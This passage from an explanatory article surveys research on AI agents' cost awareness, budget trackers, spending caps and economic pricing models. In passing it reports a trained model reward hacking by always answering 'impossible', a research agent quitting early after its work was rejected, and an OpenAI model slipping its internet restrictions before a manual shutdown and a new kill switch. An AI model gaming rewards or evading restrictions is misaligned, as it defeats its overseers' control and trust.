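One reason was that the model judged its own knowledge poorly. Its stated confidence differed from its actual accuracy by about 62 percentage points on average. The researchers used earlier questions to correct the model's confidence estimate, then put the corrected estimate in the prompt. The model's choices then followed the cost of looking things up much more closely, but its average reward rose only from 0.283 to 0.293.

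Reinforcement learning with the costs included in the reward didn't teach the model to adapt to prices either. In a programming task, training raised the model's average reward, but the model always tested its assumptions before running its code, even when running the code was the cheaper way to check them.

### Offering the model money

A prompt can also offer the model money. *The Butterfly Effect of Altering Prompts* (2024) tested offers of $1 to $1,000 on GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. The tests began in December 2023, after a social media post suggested that tips improved answers.

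In *Artificial Effort*, Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test with newer models. They gave 23 models eight tasks that economists use to measure human effort, such as adding numbers, counting zeros and solving small sudokus. Each model attempted each task 20 times under each set of instructions. Average accuracy was 68.6% when the prompt offered 50 cents per correct answer and 68.1% when it said there was no payment, a difference that chance could easily explain. Telling the models to act as human participants made no difference either.

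Belotti and colleagues explain this by saying that a language model always makes its maximum effort, because a prompt's wording doesn't change the underlying computation. That overstates the case, since reasoning models can write out more or less reasoning before they answer. The researchers had already set the reasoning effort to "high" where they could, which left little room for a tip to increase it.

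Other wording can change how well a model works. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) first had seven models choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving different numbers of lives in different countries, to work out which outcomes each model preferred. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations, and told them that a sponsor would bring about a particular outcome if their work won a competition.

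Other AI models judged the work without seeing the offers. Work done for a preferred outcome beat work done for a less preferred one in 51.2% of comparisons, which is indistinguishable from chance. But when the prompt only stressed how important it was to do well, the work beat the ordinary version 76.8% of the time. Models also did worse work when winning would fund something harmful.

Models can therefore do better work when asked, but offering them something they supposedly want isn't an effective way of asking. A price list could still work, because it shows what the model's owner would have to give up. A model trained to be helpful could respond to that information without caring about a tip, which appeals to the model's own interests, if it has any.

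### GPT as a textbook consumer

An older paper, *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2023), reported a more favorable result. It gave GPT-3.5-Turbo a standard economics test in which the model divided 100 points between two goods, such as meat and tomatoes, at prices that changed each round. Economists use this test to check whether someone's choices could all come from one stable set of preferences.

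Suppose a shopper makes these choices.

1. Meat costs 10 points and tomatoes cost 20. The shopper buys 2 units of meat and 4 of tomatoes, for 100 points.
2. Meat costs 20 points and tomatoes cost 10. The shopper buys 4 units of meat and 2 of tomatoes, again for 100 points.

In the first round, the shopper could have bought the second basket for 80 points, so they seem to prefer the first. In the second round, they could have bought the first basket for 80 points, so they seem to prefer the second, which contradicts their first choice. The shopper scores 0.8 out of 1 because the contradiction disappears only if we ignore baskets that would have saved up to 20% of the points.

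GPT completed 100 sets of 25 rounds in each of four versions of the test, which covered risk, waiting for money, sharing with a stranger, and food. Its average scores were between 0.997 and 0.999, compared with 0.963 to 0.985 for people who took the same test. GPT also bought less of a good when its relative price rose, more reliably than people did.

GPT was much less consistent when Chen and colleagues changed the wording of the prices from "1 point buys X units" to "1 unit costs Y points". The available choices were identical, but GPT's average score fell to about 0.9 in three tasks and 0.70 in the sharing task, where it tended to buy more of whatever became relatively more expensive. Giving it 11 fixed options instead of a free choice also lowered its scores. People became less consistent too, but the drop was smaller.

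A model can do well on this test without comparing its options carefully. A shopper who always spends half the money on each good gets a perfect score, because that rule matches a stable set of preferences. GPT shifted its spending further towards the cheaper good than this rule would. An agent that never buys research is also perfectly consistent. The test doesn't measure how much a right answer is worth, so it can't show that the agent is buying too little.

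Newer models also respond to prices when they shop for other people. In *PriceBench* (2026), 21 models acting as booking agents became less likely to choose an option as its price rose. GPT-5.4, which almost never bought the research it needed in EcoAgent-Bench, was among the most price-sensitive.

The two results are compatible. A booking agent can see the price and description of every option, and its whole task is to choose between them. An agent paying for its own research has to estimate what the research will add before seeing it, and has to decide whether to buy it while working on its main task.

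### The same choice in a game and in code

Wang and Xu (2026), in *AllocBench*, tested whether a model that handles a budget well in a game also does so while working. In the working version, 60 maths problems of eight types arrive one at a time. The agent can write up to three scripts, each of which solves every later problem of the same type. Three of the types make up about 85% of the problems, so the agent should save its scripts for types that keep coming back.

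The game version replaces the maths problems with coloured balls drawn from a bag. The agent can keep up to three colours, and it collects every later ball of a colour it has kept. The sequences and the best strategy are the same as in the maths version. An intermediate version uses the maths problems and requires code, but gives credit even if the code is wrong. The table shows the share of each model's purchases that were of a colour or type it was seeing for the first time.

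| Model | Coloured balls | Code that nobody checks | Working scripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28% | 99% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4% | 92% | 99% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 15% | 85% | 88% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24% | 39% | 100% |

Buying at first sight may have been reasonable, because the models didn't know how common each type was. If every mixture of types had been equally likely, waiting for a type to appear twice would have earned 37.0 points on average and buying immediately 36.7. In the sequences Wang and Xu used, the gap was much larger, at 43.0 to 34.6. The stronger evidence that the models weren't acting as rational consumers is that they chose differently when the same decision involved writing code.

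Wang and Xu suggest that the models planned poorly because of their training. Developers often train coding models on unrelated problems and reward each solution separately, so the models are never rewarded for saving effort for a later problem. This explanation is plausible but untested. The two GPT models also ran with their reasoning turned off, and might have planned better with it on.

In another experiment, Wang and Xu charged Claude Haiku for each purchase. When the charge rose from 0 to 24 points, the share of new colours it bought at first sight fell from 23% to 6%. In the version with unchecked code, the share stayed near 100%. They conclude that Haiku responds to price in the game but not when it has to write code.

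Haiku's total scores suggest that it responded only weakly to the higher price, even in the game. At a price of 24 points, almost nothing was worth buying, and a perfect player would have finished just above zero. Haiku lost an average of 33 points in the game and 39 in the code version. To lose 33 points, it must still have bought nearly all the colours it was allowed. The higher price made Haiku wait longer before buying but hardly reduced how much it bought.

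## Showing AI agents what they have spent

A price list is of limited use to an agent that can't estimate how much budget or work remains. Researchers use the term "budget awareness" for an agent's ability to estimate, while working, how much of its budget finishing will take and whether it can finish. Displays helped Connecticut households respond to peak prices, and an agent's owner can try something similar by adding a running total of the agent's spending to the text it reads.

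### A spending display for search agents

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), a team mostly from Google, tested such a display, called Budget Tracker, in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*. Their agents answered obscure questions by searching the web and reading pages, with separate limits on searches and page visits. After every tool call, the tracker added a line showing how many of each the agent had used and had left. The agent's opening instructions also included advice on what to do at each stage.

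| Budget left | Searches at a time | Pages at a time | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% or more | 3–5 | up to 2–3 | Explore broadly |
| 30–70% | 2–3 | 1–2 | Fill particular gaps |
| 10–30% | 1 | at most 1 | Check one fact or finish |
| Under 10% | 1 search or page, if essential | | Answer, or admit to having no answer |

With limits of 100 searches and 100 page visits, the tracker improved accuracy slightly, by 1.0 to 2.6 percentage points, for all three models on all three sets of questions. The next table shows how costs changed when Gemini 2.5 Pro answered questions from BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions that require persistent searching. The last column is the cost per question divided by the share of right answers.

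| Agent | Limit on each tool | Searches made | Right answers | Cost per question | Cost per right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tracker | 10 | 7.9 | 10.3% | 5.2¢ | 50¢ |
| No tracker | 30 | 13.8 | 10.5% | 8.0¢ | 76¢ |
| No tracker | 100 | 14.2 | 12.6% | 9.9¢ | 79¢ |
| Tracker | 10 | 8.5 | 12.8% | 6.8¢ | 53¢ |

Liu and colleagues emphasise that an agent with the tracker and a limit of 10 did as well as an agent with no tracker and a limit of 100, and cost 31% less. That comparison changes both the limit and the tracker. When both agents had a limit of 10, the tracker raised the cost per question by 31% and the cost per correct answer slightly. The agent with the tracker answered more questions correctly because it used more of its allowance.

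Raising the search limit did little without the tracker. When the limit was ten times higher, the agent made fewer than twice as many searches and its accuracy rose by 2.3 points. At a limit of 50, it used all its searches on fewer than 1% of questions. It usually stopped because it had found a plausible answer or seemed to be stuck, and the text it was working from didn't show that most of its searches were left. The limit's shadow price was already close to zero for this agent, so raising the limit further couldn't achieve much.

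The tracker helped more when the limit was tighter. Liu and colleagues gave 500 software-repair tasks to a coding agent running Gemini 3 Flash. With a limit of 50 tool calls per task, the agent fixed 36.8% of the problems without the tracker and 55.4% with it. The cost per task was almost the same, so each successful repair cost 34 cents instead of 50. Without the tracker, the agent used 46 calls on average, which suggests that many runs hit the limit before the agent had a working repair. With a limit of 70 calls, the tracker still raised the success rate from 63% to 70%, but the cost of a successful repair fell by only about a cent.

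These experiments don't separate the effect of the running total from the effect of the advice. An owner who shows an agent only the running total might see a smaller improvement.

### Planning with the budget in view

Liu and colleagues also built BATS (Budget Aware Test-time Scaling), which brings the remaining budget into the agent's planning and checking. It works like this:

1. The agent sorts the clues in a question into broad ones, which can produce candidates, and narrow ones, which are better for checking a candidate.
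2. It keeps a branching checklist of things to try, records what each one cost, and adds or drops branches according to the budget left.
3. When it proposes an answer, the model checks the answer against every clue. It then accepts the answer, continues along the same line or switches to another, depending partly on whether it can afford to continue.
4. It starts new attempts until the budget runs out, and the model picks the best of the accepted answers.

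With Gemini 2.5 Pro and limits of 100, BATS answered 24.6% of the BrowseComp questions, nearly twice as many as the ordinary agent. But it made 87 searches per question instead of 14 and cost about $1.10 instead of 10 cents. Each additional right answer therefore cost about $8. That price could be worthwhile for a pharmaceutical company but too high for someone checking a trivia answer.

It is fairer to compare BATS with another way of spending more money, such as asking the ordinary agent the same question repeatedly and taking the most common answer. On a set of Chinese questions, a version of BATS that stopped at its first accepted answer got about 37% right for 23 cents per question. Repeatedly asking the ordinary agent cost more than twice as much and was about as accurate.

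### Asking agents what the rest will cost

Budget Tracker shows an agent what it has spent, but the agent still has to estimate what the rest of the task will need. In BAGEN, Lin and colleagues tested how well agents make this estimate, separately from how well they do the task.

1. The agent works on a task without any budget constraint, and the researchers record what each step costs.
2. They show the same model the record up to the end of one step, along with the total spent so far and a limit for the whole task.
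3. They ask for a lower and an upper estimate of the remaining cost, or the verdict "impossible" if the agent can't finish within the limit.
4. They compare the reply with what happened in the recorded run, and repeat the question for every step except the last.

Suppose a successful run used 2,000 tokens, 800 of them by the end of the third step. An estimate of 1,000 to 1,400 remaining tokens would contain the true number, 1,200, while an estimate of 500 to 900 would be too low. Asking for the estimate after the run keeps the tokens used for estimating out of the task's total.

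The five models solved box-pushing puzzles, looked up answers, repaired software and managed a simulated warehouse. In the warehouse, they had to estimate money, time and storage space instead of tokens. Gemini 3.1 Pro got the best result overall in the warehouse, where its ranges contained the amount actually used 50% of the time. In many other cases, the ranges contained it less than 25% of the time.

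The models tended to underestimate their use throughout the run, in all 20 combinations of model and task. On any given task, the weaker models tended to underestimate by more. The agents had to estimate from the unfinished run, without totals from earlier runs to learn from.

An agent's success at the tasks was a poor predictor of how well it estimated. The correlation between the two was about 0.35, so differences in success explain only about 12% of the differences in estimation. (Lin and colleagues say in one place that this figure is for the ranges, and in another that it is for the verdicts on whether the agent could finish.) In the software tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest success rate, at 72%, but its ranges were correct only 30% of the time. GPT-5.2 Instant succeeded on 58% of the tasks and gave correct ranges 44% of the time. An owner therefore can't assume that the most capable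 agent will give the most reliable estimates.

### Stopping on the agent's own warning

A verdict of "impossible" could save money if the models reached it early enough, but they usually reached it late. In runs that eventually failed, they still judged success possible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. Their verdicts became much more pessimistic only in the last fifth of the run.

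Lin and colleagues nevertheless calculated the effect of stopping each run at the first "impossible". This would have saved between 28% (with Claude Opus 4.7) and 64% (with GPT-5.2 Instant) of the tokens in failed runs. It would also have stopped some runs that would have succeeded, lowering success rates by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on the value of a success. Suppose an owner runs 100 tasks of 10,000 tokens each and 40 of them fail. Halving the tokens used by the failures saves 200,000 tokens. If the rule also leads to three fewer successes, it is worthwhile only when a success is worth less than about 67,000 tokens, nearly seven times the number used by an average task.

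The savings varied widely between tasks. The rule saved 42–91% in the warehouse, which raised the average, but the researchers had deliberately put half of the targets there out of reach. In the software tasks it saved 7–51% and never stopped a run that would have succeeded, though each model had only 18 to 40 failed runs to learn from. In the question-answering tasks it saved almost nothing for four of the five models, because most runs ended within a few steps. The calculation leaves out the tokens used to ask the agent for its verdict at every step, which would matter most in short runs.

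### What training improved

Lin and colleagues then trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to estimate costs in the puzzle task. They began with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate correct replies. Afterward, it correctly judged whether a run could finish about 90% of the time, up from 25.5%. Random guessing would have scored 50%, so the original model may have scored low partly because it didn't reply in the required format.

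Predicting ranges was harder to learn. The original model's ranges contained the actual token use 10.5% of the time. Fine-tuning on ranges that extended 30% either side of the actual figure raised this to 37%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 47%. Much wider ranges contained the actual figure over 90% of the time, but a range 2,000 tokens wide is little help when the whole budget is 2,500 tokens.

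Reinforcement learning without the fine-tuning taught the model to reply "impossible" every time, a form of reward hacking. A correct range earned up to 1.8, depending on how narrow it was, while a correct "impossible" earned only 0.2. But half of the test cases really were impossible, so always giving that reply raised the model's average reward from 0.02 before training to 0.1.

Even after fine-tuning, reinforcement learning sometimes made the models' estimates worse. The share of one model's ranges that contained the true cost fell from 53% to 13%. Models trained on one task also kept only 17–36% of their reward when they moved to another, so a company might have to train its agents separately for each kind of work and retrain them as the work changes.

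### When a tighter budget produces a longer answer

Stating a budget can also fail because the model may not follow it. Han, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Token-Budget-Aware LLM Reasoning*, asked GPT-4o mini to add up the hours in a week of after-work activities. Its answer took 258 tokens without a budget, 86 when asked to use fewer than 50, and 157 when asked to use fewer than 10. All three answers were correct.

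Han and colleagues call this rebound "token elasticity", but it has little to do with elasticity in economics. In this example there was no price, and cutting the stated budget by 80% increased the model's token use by 83%, whereas a consumer with less money would normally buy less. Han and colleagues think the model can't meet a very tight limit, so it ignores the limit and goes back to reasoning at length.

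Their method, TALE, avoids the problem by having the model first estimate how many tokens a question needs, then putting that number in the prompt as a target. Across six sets of maths questions, GPT-4o mini's answers became 68% shorter on average and cost 59% less, while accuracy fell from 83.8% to 81.0%. Accuracy fell more on college-level questions, from 78% to 70%. A newer reasoning model, o3-mini, lost less than one point of accuracy on the same questions and wrote 42% fewer tokens.

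TALE works even though BAGEN found models to be poor at estimating costs. The number in the prompt can be inaccurate, as long as it is low enough to discourage padding and high enough that the model still responds to it.

### Finishing with room to spare

An agent can also stop too early because it underestimates how much room it has left. Cognition's *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025) reports this problem in the company's coding agent, Devin. A model's context window is the amount of text it can take into account at once. Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes took shortcuts or left tasks unfinished when it estimated that it was near the end of the window, even though it had plenty of space left. Its estimates of the remaining tokens were precise but consistently too low.

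Sonnet 4.5 underestimated how much context it had left, which encourages stopping early. Engineers call this behaviour "context anxiety". The models in BAGEN instead underestimated how much they still needed to spend, which encourages overspending.

Cognition's engineers put reminders at both the beginning and the end of the prompt to discourage Sonnet from finishing too soon. They also turned on a million-token context window but capped the model's use at 200,000 tokens, after which it worked normally. Cognition gives no figures for how often the problem occurred, but its account suggests that an agent's behaviour can depend on how much context it appears to have, as well as how much it actually has.

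In *Lost in Context*, Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues (2026) measured the problem using the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs between three pegs. With n discs, the shortest solution takes 2<sup>n</sup> − 1 moves, so 12 discs need 4,095. All the puzzles fitted within the models' limits, but abandoning a puzzle as too long accounted for 73% of failures by Claude Sonnet 3.7, 66% by DeepSeek R1 and 11% by Sonnet 4.5, the model that had caused trouble for Cognition.

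Models overestimated their token use by 24% in runs with such complaints and underestimated it by 19% in the other runs. Igbinedion and colleagues conclude that overestimating the work leads models to give up. But they asked for these estimates after each run, so a model might equally have adjusted its estimate to fit what it had just done. Even when the model solved the puzzle, runs with complaints used 54% more tokens. Fine-tuning a model on successful solutions without complaints reduced the problem by more than half, so it is at least partly a habit that training can change.

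AI agents sometimes stop early even when they can check their budgets. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes two long research projects in which agents had limits on tokens, computing and time, and could check all three whenever they liked. Both projects finished with more than half of their token budget unused. One agent declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own automated reviewer had rejected the paper again. Stopping early is sensible when more work wouldn't help, but the rejected paper probably had room for improvement.

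Newer models can also clear space by summarising their earlier work and discarding the original text. In *Letting Models Manage Their Own Context* (2026), researchers told models to consider doing this only after using 85% of their allowance, and most waited until about then. Without that instruction, Claude Opus first did it after using a median of 16% of its 128,000-token allowance.

Clearing space so early can make sense, because it leaves the model less text to process at each later step. With an allowance of 32,000 tokens, the Kimi K3 model processed 41% fewer tokens in total when it managed its own text. But a summary may leave out a detail the agent needs later, as Cognition found when it relied on Sonnet's own notes.

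### Putting the budget into the search itself

All these displays depend on the model reacting sensibly to a number. Instead, an ordinary program can read the number and control what the model does next, much as Ontario's thermostats adjusted the cooling without their owners' help.

Li, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Spend Less, Reason Better*, applied this idea to agents that answer questions by looking things up. Their program keeps several unfinished lines of research open at once. After each step, the model scores how much closer that step brought it to an answer. The program then chooses which line to continue at random, but with better odds for higher scores:

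weight of a line = score<sup>1/r</sup>

Here r is the fraction of the budget that remains. Suppose one line has a score of 0.8 and another has 0.4.

| Budget left | Chance of continuing the better line |
|---|---|
| 100% | 67% |
| 50% | 80% |
| 25% | 94% |
| 10% | 99.9% |

The agent therefore explores while it has budget left and concentrates on its best lead as the budget runs out. This method has the same aim as Budget Tracker's advice, but the model can't ignore it.

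Li and colleagues compared the program with repeated independent attempts followed by a vote. Using the open model GPT-OSS-20B on four sets of questions, the program got 33.8% of answers exactly right with 5 tool calls, while repeated attempts needed 20 calls to reach 33.4%. In a separate test with 10 calls, taking the remaining budget out of the formula reduced accuracy from 38.8% to 30.9%. Much of the benefit therefore came from including the remaining budget.

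The team didn't compare its program with BATS, so it isn't clear which makes better use of a given budget. Its token limit also counted only the text the model wrote, not the text it read, and a program that moves between several lines of research might have to reread a lot.

Knowing how much money is left still doesn't tell a program which steps give good value. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Budget-Aware LLM Discovery via Cost-Calibrated Frontier Utility*, addressed this with CostAda, a program for problems such as packing circles into a square. A language model repeatedly writes and improves candidate programs, and CostAda decides which group of candidates to develop next. When a step improves on the best result so far, the group gets credit according to this formula:

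credit = gain ÷ (1 + s × ln(1 + cost))

Here, s is the share of the budget already spent, with a small minimum, and cost is a multiple of a typical step's cost. Suppose two steps bring the same gain, but one costs 1 and the other 6. The cheaper step gets 46% more credit than the other when half the budget is gone, and 74% more near the end. A strict rule of gain per dollar would give it six times as much, so CostAda's penalty for expensive steps is fairly mild.

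Zhang and colleagues also prove that ignoring cost can be very wasteful. Suppose ten groups of candidates bring equal gains per step, but nine cost ten times as much as the other one. With a large budget, any method that ignores cost will, for some arrangement of the groups, achieve on average at most about a fifth of the possible gain. A method that tries each group once and then chooses groups by gain per dollar gets close to the maximum.

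That is a worst case, but CostAda also did well in practice. The researchers tested it on eight problems with two language models, using budgets of $1 and $5, and ran each combination three times. It had the best average result in all 16 combinations. In 13 of them, it matched the final result of the better of two rival methods with at most half the budget. Neither rival took the remaining budget into account.

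CostAda behaves more like a rational consumer than an agent with a spending display does, because it compares what each step achieved with what it cost. This is possible because a computer can score every candidate immediately. An agent researching a question or writing a report usually has no such score, so a program guiding it would have to rely on the model's own judgement of its progress, as Li and colleagues' program does.

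## Spending caps on AI agents compared with prices

A program that reads an agent's budget can also enforce it. Companies usually cap what a team or an access key spends in a month. One agent stuck in a loop can use most of the monthly cap before anybody notices, and the bill doesn't show which task caused it. TokenOps, a system Microsoft described in 2026, instead caps each run, meaning one task from its first model call to its last.

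### How TokenOps limits a run

TokenOps labels every call with the ID of its run, including calls made by helper agents on other computers. It records each call, adds the cost to the run's account, and checks the account before allowing the next call. Its ten rules usually begin by steering the run, which means changing the next call, and halt the run only as a last resort.

| What the software detects | What it does |
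|---|---|
| The run has spent about 80% of its budget | Switches to a cheaper model, shortens the prompt and tells the agent to answer from what it has |
| The next call could cost more than the run has left | Limits the length of the reply or halts the run |
| The same action keeps producing the same result | Tells the agent to change course, then halts the run if it doesn't |
| The budget is gone | Halts the run until a person resumes it |

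Ordinary code applies these rules, so most of them work even if the model takes no interest in cost.

An early version had a bug that let runs spend twice their budget. One agent did research and another summarised its findings, but each kept its own count of spending, so a $2 cap on the run let each agent spend $2. Microsoft fixed this by having both agents use one shared account. By default, though, each computer reads a local copy of that account and updates the shared one after each call, so agents working at the same moment could still slightly exceed the cap. Checking the shared account before every call enforces the cap more strictly but is slower.

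In 27 trials, the average cost of a run fell from 6.8 cents without TokenOps to 1.4 cents with it, and the number of runs that finished within the cap rose from 18 to 26. The second measure favours TokenOps, because a run without it could complete the task and still count as a failure for exceeding the cap. Microsoft compared TokenOps only with having no controls, and says the system can't determine whether an answer was right or worth the money.

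### Budgets for agents that hire other agents

Under the Agent Contracts framework, which Ye and Tan published in January 2026, a contract can cap an agent's tokens, model calls, web searches, rounds of revision, running time and spending in dollars. The agent has to stop when it reaches any one of these caps.

An agent can pass part of its budget to sub-agents, but their budgets can't add up to more than its own. For example, an agent with 100,000 tokens and three sub-agents can give them at most 100,000 tokens in total.

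1. It keeps 10,000 tokens in reserve. (Ye and Tan suggest 10–15%.)
2. It divides the other 90,000 according to how hard it expects each job to be, giving the helpers 40,000, 30,000 and 20,000.
3. The first helper finishes after using 25,000 and returns the other 15,000.
4. The reserve is now 25,000, which the agent can give to a helper that needs more.

The helpers can hire their own helpers under the same rule, so the total budget stays the same however many agents join the task.

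Ye and Tan tested contracts on 70 programming problems, with one agent writing code and another reviewing it. Under a contract, the pair could use up to 50,000 tokens and three rounds of revision, and could see how much of each they had used. Without a contract, they had no token limit and up to six rounds. The contract cut average use from 34,606 tokens to 3,461 and the standard deviation from about 73,000 tokens to 3,200, which suggests that a few runaway attempts accounted for much of the token use without a contract.

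The 50,000-token cap can't have produced this saving directly. Token use across the 70 runs under contract had a standard deviation of only 3,200, so none of them could have reached 50,000. The saving must have come from the other limits, the messages about the budget, or both.

The agents solved 42 problems without a contract and 37 with one. Chance could explain the difference (p = 0.13), but 70 problems are too few to rule out a real loss. If the loss was real, the contract saved about 436,000 tokens for each solution lost. Even if all of them were output tokens, they would have cost only $11 at Claude Opus 5's price. A company paying its engineers $100 an hour might prefer the extra solutions.

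In another test, three agents researched and wrote reports on 50 topics. Their budgets never added up to more than the total, but one agent with a limit of 40,000 tokens used 56,000 before the software stopped it. Like Anthropic's session budgets, the software can't interrupt a call already under way. An owner can reduce the overshoot by limiting the length of each reply, as TokenOps does when a run is short of money.

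A limit can also help an agent finish. When Ye and Tan asked agents to write crisis messages, one without limits kept evaluating its own work and never submitted anything, but the same agent completed the task under a contract that set limits.

### What a cap cuts off

Suppose an agent has spent $9 of its $10 limit and needs another $2 to finish a report worth $50. The $9 can't be recovered, so halting the run saves $2 and loses a $50 report. Microsoft warns that halting a legitimate run causes the outage the cap was supposed to prevent. A person can often resume the run, but an agent that stops at midnight may have to wait until morning.

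Time limits have the same drawback. Ye and Tan gave agents 50 logic puzzles under different settings. With a 30-second limit and no extended reasoning, the agents solved 35 and ran out of time on 13. With a 90-second limit and moderate reasoning, they solved 43 and ran out of time on 5. Because the time limit and the amount of reasoning changed together, the test doesn't isolate the effect of the shorter limit.

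A cap can also leave the most valuable work undone. HockeyStack sells AI agents that research companies for sales teams. Its chief executive writes in *We Made Our AI Agents Cost-Aware* (Gündüz, 2026) that the company first tried to control costs with hard limits. Agents reached their limits halfway through a list, skipped the most valuable companies and left incomplete results for people to clean up.

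HockeyStack then removed the limits and showed its agents a price list. A simple web search cost 1 credit, a thorough one cost 5, and a phone number cost 10. Over four weeks and 12,000 runs, agents that saw the list spent an average of 19.8 credits per run, compared with 34.2 for agents that didn't. Both groups completed about 97% of their tasks. The agents that saw prices bought 68% fewer phone numbers and used thorough searches mainly for questions that needed them.

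These agents seem to have responded to prices far more sensibly than those in EcoAgent-Bench. But neither group had a cap, so the comparison doesn't show that prices work better than caps. HockeyStack gives no figures for its earlier trial of caps, and it graded the agents' work itself. At least one of its numbers also looks wrong. Gündüz says a customer running 200 agents a day would save about $28,000 a year, but if each agent ran once a day, the saving at 8 cents a credit would be about $84,000.

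The trial of caps might also have gone better if HockeyStack had sorted each list by value, so that the agents reached the least valuable companies last, when the budget ran out. Wrong prices caused trouble too. HockeyStack once listed phone numbers at 50 credits, five times their real cost, and the agents stopped buying them even for sales campaigns that depended on phone calls.

### Weitzman's comparison of prices and limits

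The economist Martin Weitzman worked out in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) whether a price or a limit is better when the cost of cutting back is uncertain.

Suppose a company wants one team to use fewer tokens so that other teams can have them. It expects the best cut to be 10 million tokens a day. At that point, it estimates, cutting another million would cost the team $10 in lost work and bring the other teams $10 in benefits. The company can order the team to cut 10 million, or it can charge $10 per million and let the team decide. Weitzman's formula for the advantage of the price is:

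Δ = σ² ÷ (2C''²) × (B'' + C'')

- Δ (delta) is the average amount, in money, by which the price does better than the limit. If it is negative, the limit does better.
- σ² (sigma squared) is the variance of the cost of cutting one more unit, or the average squared error in the company's estimate of it.
- C'' is how much the cost of cutting one more unit rises with each unit already cut. It is positive, because the team gives up its least useful work first.
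- B'' is how much the benefit of cutting one more unit changes with each unit already cut. It is negative, because the other teams put the first tokens they receive to the best use.

Suppose C'' is 2, so the team's cost per million rises by $2 with each million it cuts. The formula gives σ²/8 if B'' is −1, so the price is better, and −σ²/4 if B'' is −4, so the limit is better.

Suppose the team's cost is equally likely to be $2 higher or $2 lower than the company expected, so σ² is 4. If the cost is $2 higher, a team facing the $10 price cuts only 9 million tokens. It keeps the tenth million, and with it work worth $11 (the average of $10 and $12).

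If B'' is −1, the tenth million would have brought the other teams $10.50, so the company is 50 cents better off than under the limit. If B'' is −4, it would have brought them $12, so the company is $1 worse off. If the team's cost is $2 lower than expected, it cuts 11 million, and the company is again 50 cents better off in the first case and $1 worse off in the second. These results match the formula's σ²/8 and −σ²/4.

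Weitzman assumes that the company sets the price or the limit once and then cannot change it for a while. The choice between them matters less if software can revise either one every few minutes and the team can adjust just as quickly.

The price does worse than a limit if the team's costs of cutting back tend to be high when cuts are most valuable. For example, AI customers may want the most computing when the grid is short of power. A price would then bring the smallest cuts when the grid needed the largest ones, and a limit would avoid this.

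### Ordinary overspending and sudden harm

A price suits ordinary overspending better than a cap does. If an agent wastes $100, the company loses $100, whether that is the first $100 of the month or the last. The benefit of saving another dollar hardly changes, so B'' is close to zero and the formula becomes σ² ÷ 2C'', which is always positive.

A cap is better than a price when harm rises steeply past some point. Weitzman gives the example of an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of flights. Offering airlines a price per flight would attract the cheapest planes but might not bring enough of them, so he would order the flights even at a higher cost. A power grid has a similar threshold. Using the last spare megawatt does little harm, but going beyond it can cause a blackout, which is the best argument for compulsory power cuts. A company can face a threshold too if all its agents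 share one prepaid account and stop when it runs out.

AI laboratories also use direct limits against harms unrelated to spending. In September 2026, one of OpenAI's research models found a gap in its internet restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. Monitoring software raised an alert, which a person acknowledged, but the run didn't stop automatically. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*, staff shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later.

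In November, OpenAI introduced Control Room, which can stop a research job within 35 seconds of being ordered to. Raj (2026) explains how it works in *Stopped in 35 secs*. Each job gets an ID, and the software that runs the models checks with Control Room that the job still has permission before generating more text. There is a delay because the software briefly stores recent permissions instead of asking Control Room at every request.

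If Control Room fails, the software refuses every request, even those from harmless jobs. OpenAI therefore accepts the risk of interrupting a lot of useful research to make sure it can stop a dangerous job. A company worried only about a large bill would probably let the requests through. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes several layers of protection, so that one failure needn't lead to harm. A stop order helps only if the monitoring detects the problem.

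### When nobody responds to the price

Weitzman's formula assumes that whoever faces the price compares it with the cost of cutting back and chooses the most profitable amount. Some of the agents described earlier barely changed their behaviour when their budgets changed. If an agent like that faces a price and nobody else acts on it, the agent's use doesn't fall, even if the harm rises only gently as use grows. The two agents that ran up a $47,000 bill needed a cap because neither they nor anyone else was responding to the cost, even though their overspending had no dangerous threshold.

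An unpredictable response also weakens the case for a price. In a footnote, Weitzman lets the strength of the response vary:

Δ = σ²B''(1 + δ²) ÷ (2C''²) + σ² ÷ (2C'')

Here δ² (delta squared) is the variance of the response to a price change, with the response measured as a multiple of its expected value. When δ² is zero, the formula is the same as the original. If the team is equally likely to respond twice as strongly as the company expects or not at all, the average response is what the company expected, but δ² is 1. With C'' at 2 and B'' at −1, the price's advantage of σ²/8 then disappears, and with any more variation the limit would be better.

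This extension still assumes that the team does what is best for itself and that only the company is uncertain. A confused agent is worse, because it might cut its most valuable work and keep the rest.

A company can avoid relying on the agent by charging the team that owns it. Weitzman found that prices become more attractive as the number of independent users grows, because each can respond to its own costs. A limit on one team did better than a price when C'' was 2 and B'' was −4. If the company instead wants the same total cut from four similar teams whose costs vary independently, the price is better by σ²/8. Teams with little to lose cut more than teams with urgent work, and the errors partly cancel out in the total.

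Weitzman noted that companies hardly ever used internal prices to manage their own resources. Ford and General Motors had tried them on a small scale and gone back to ordinary planning. Google's computing auctions, held more than 30 years later, were an exception.

### Combining a price with a limit

A company can combine spending caps with prices. *Effluent charges and licenses under uncertainty* (Roberts and Spence, 1976) proposed such a combination for controlling pollution. The regulator issues a fixed number of licences, which firms can trade. A firm that pollutes more than its licences allow pays a charge on the excess, and a firm that pollutes less receives a smaller payment for each unused licence.

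Suppose a company gives its teams licences for a total of 100 million tokens a month. A team pays the company $12 for each million tokens it uses beyond its licences and receives $4 for each million it leaves unused. A team with licences for 10 million pays $24 if it uses 12 million and receives $12 if it uses 7 million. Teams can also sell each other licences. The price per million stays between $4 and $12, because no team would pay another team more than the company charges or accept less than the company pays.

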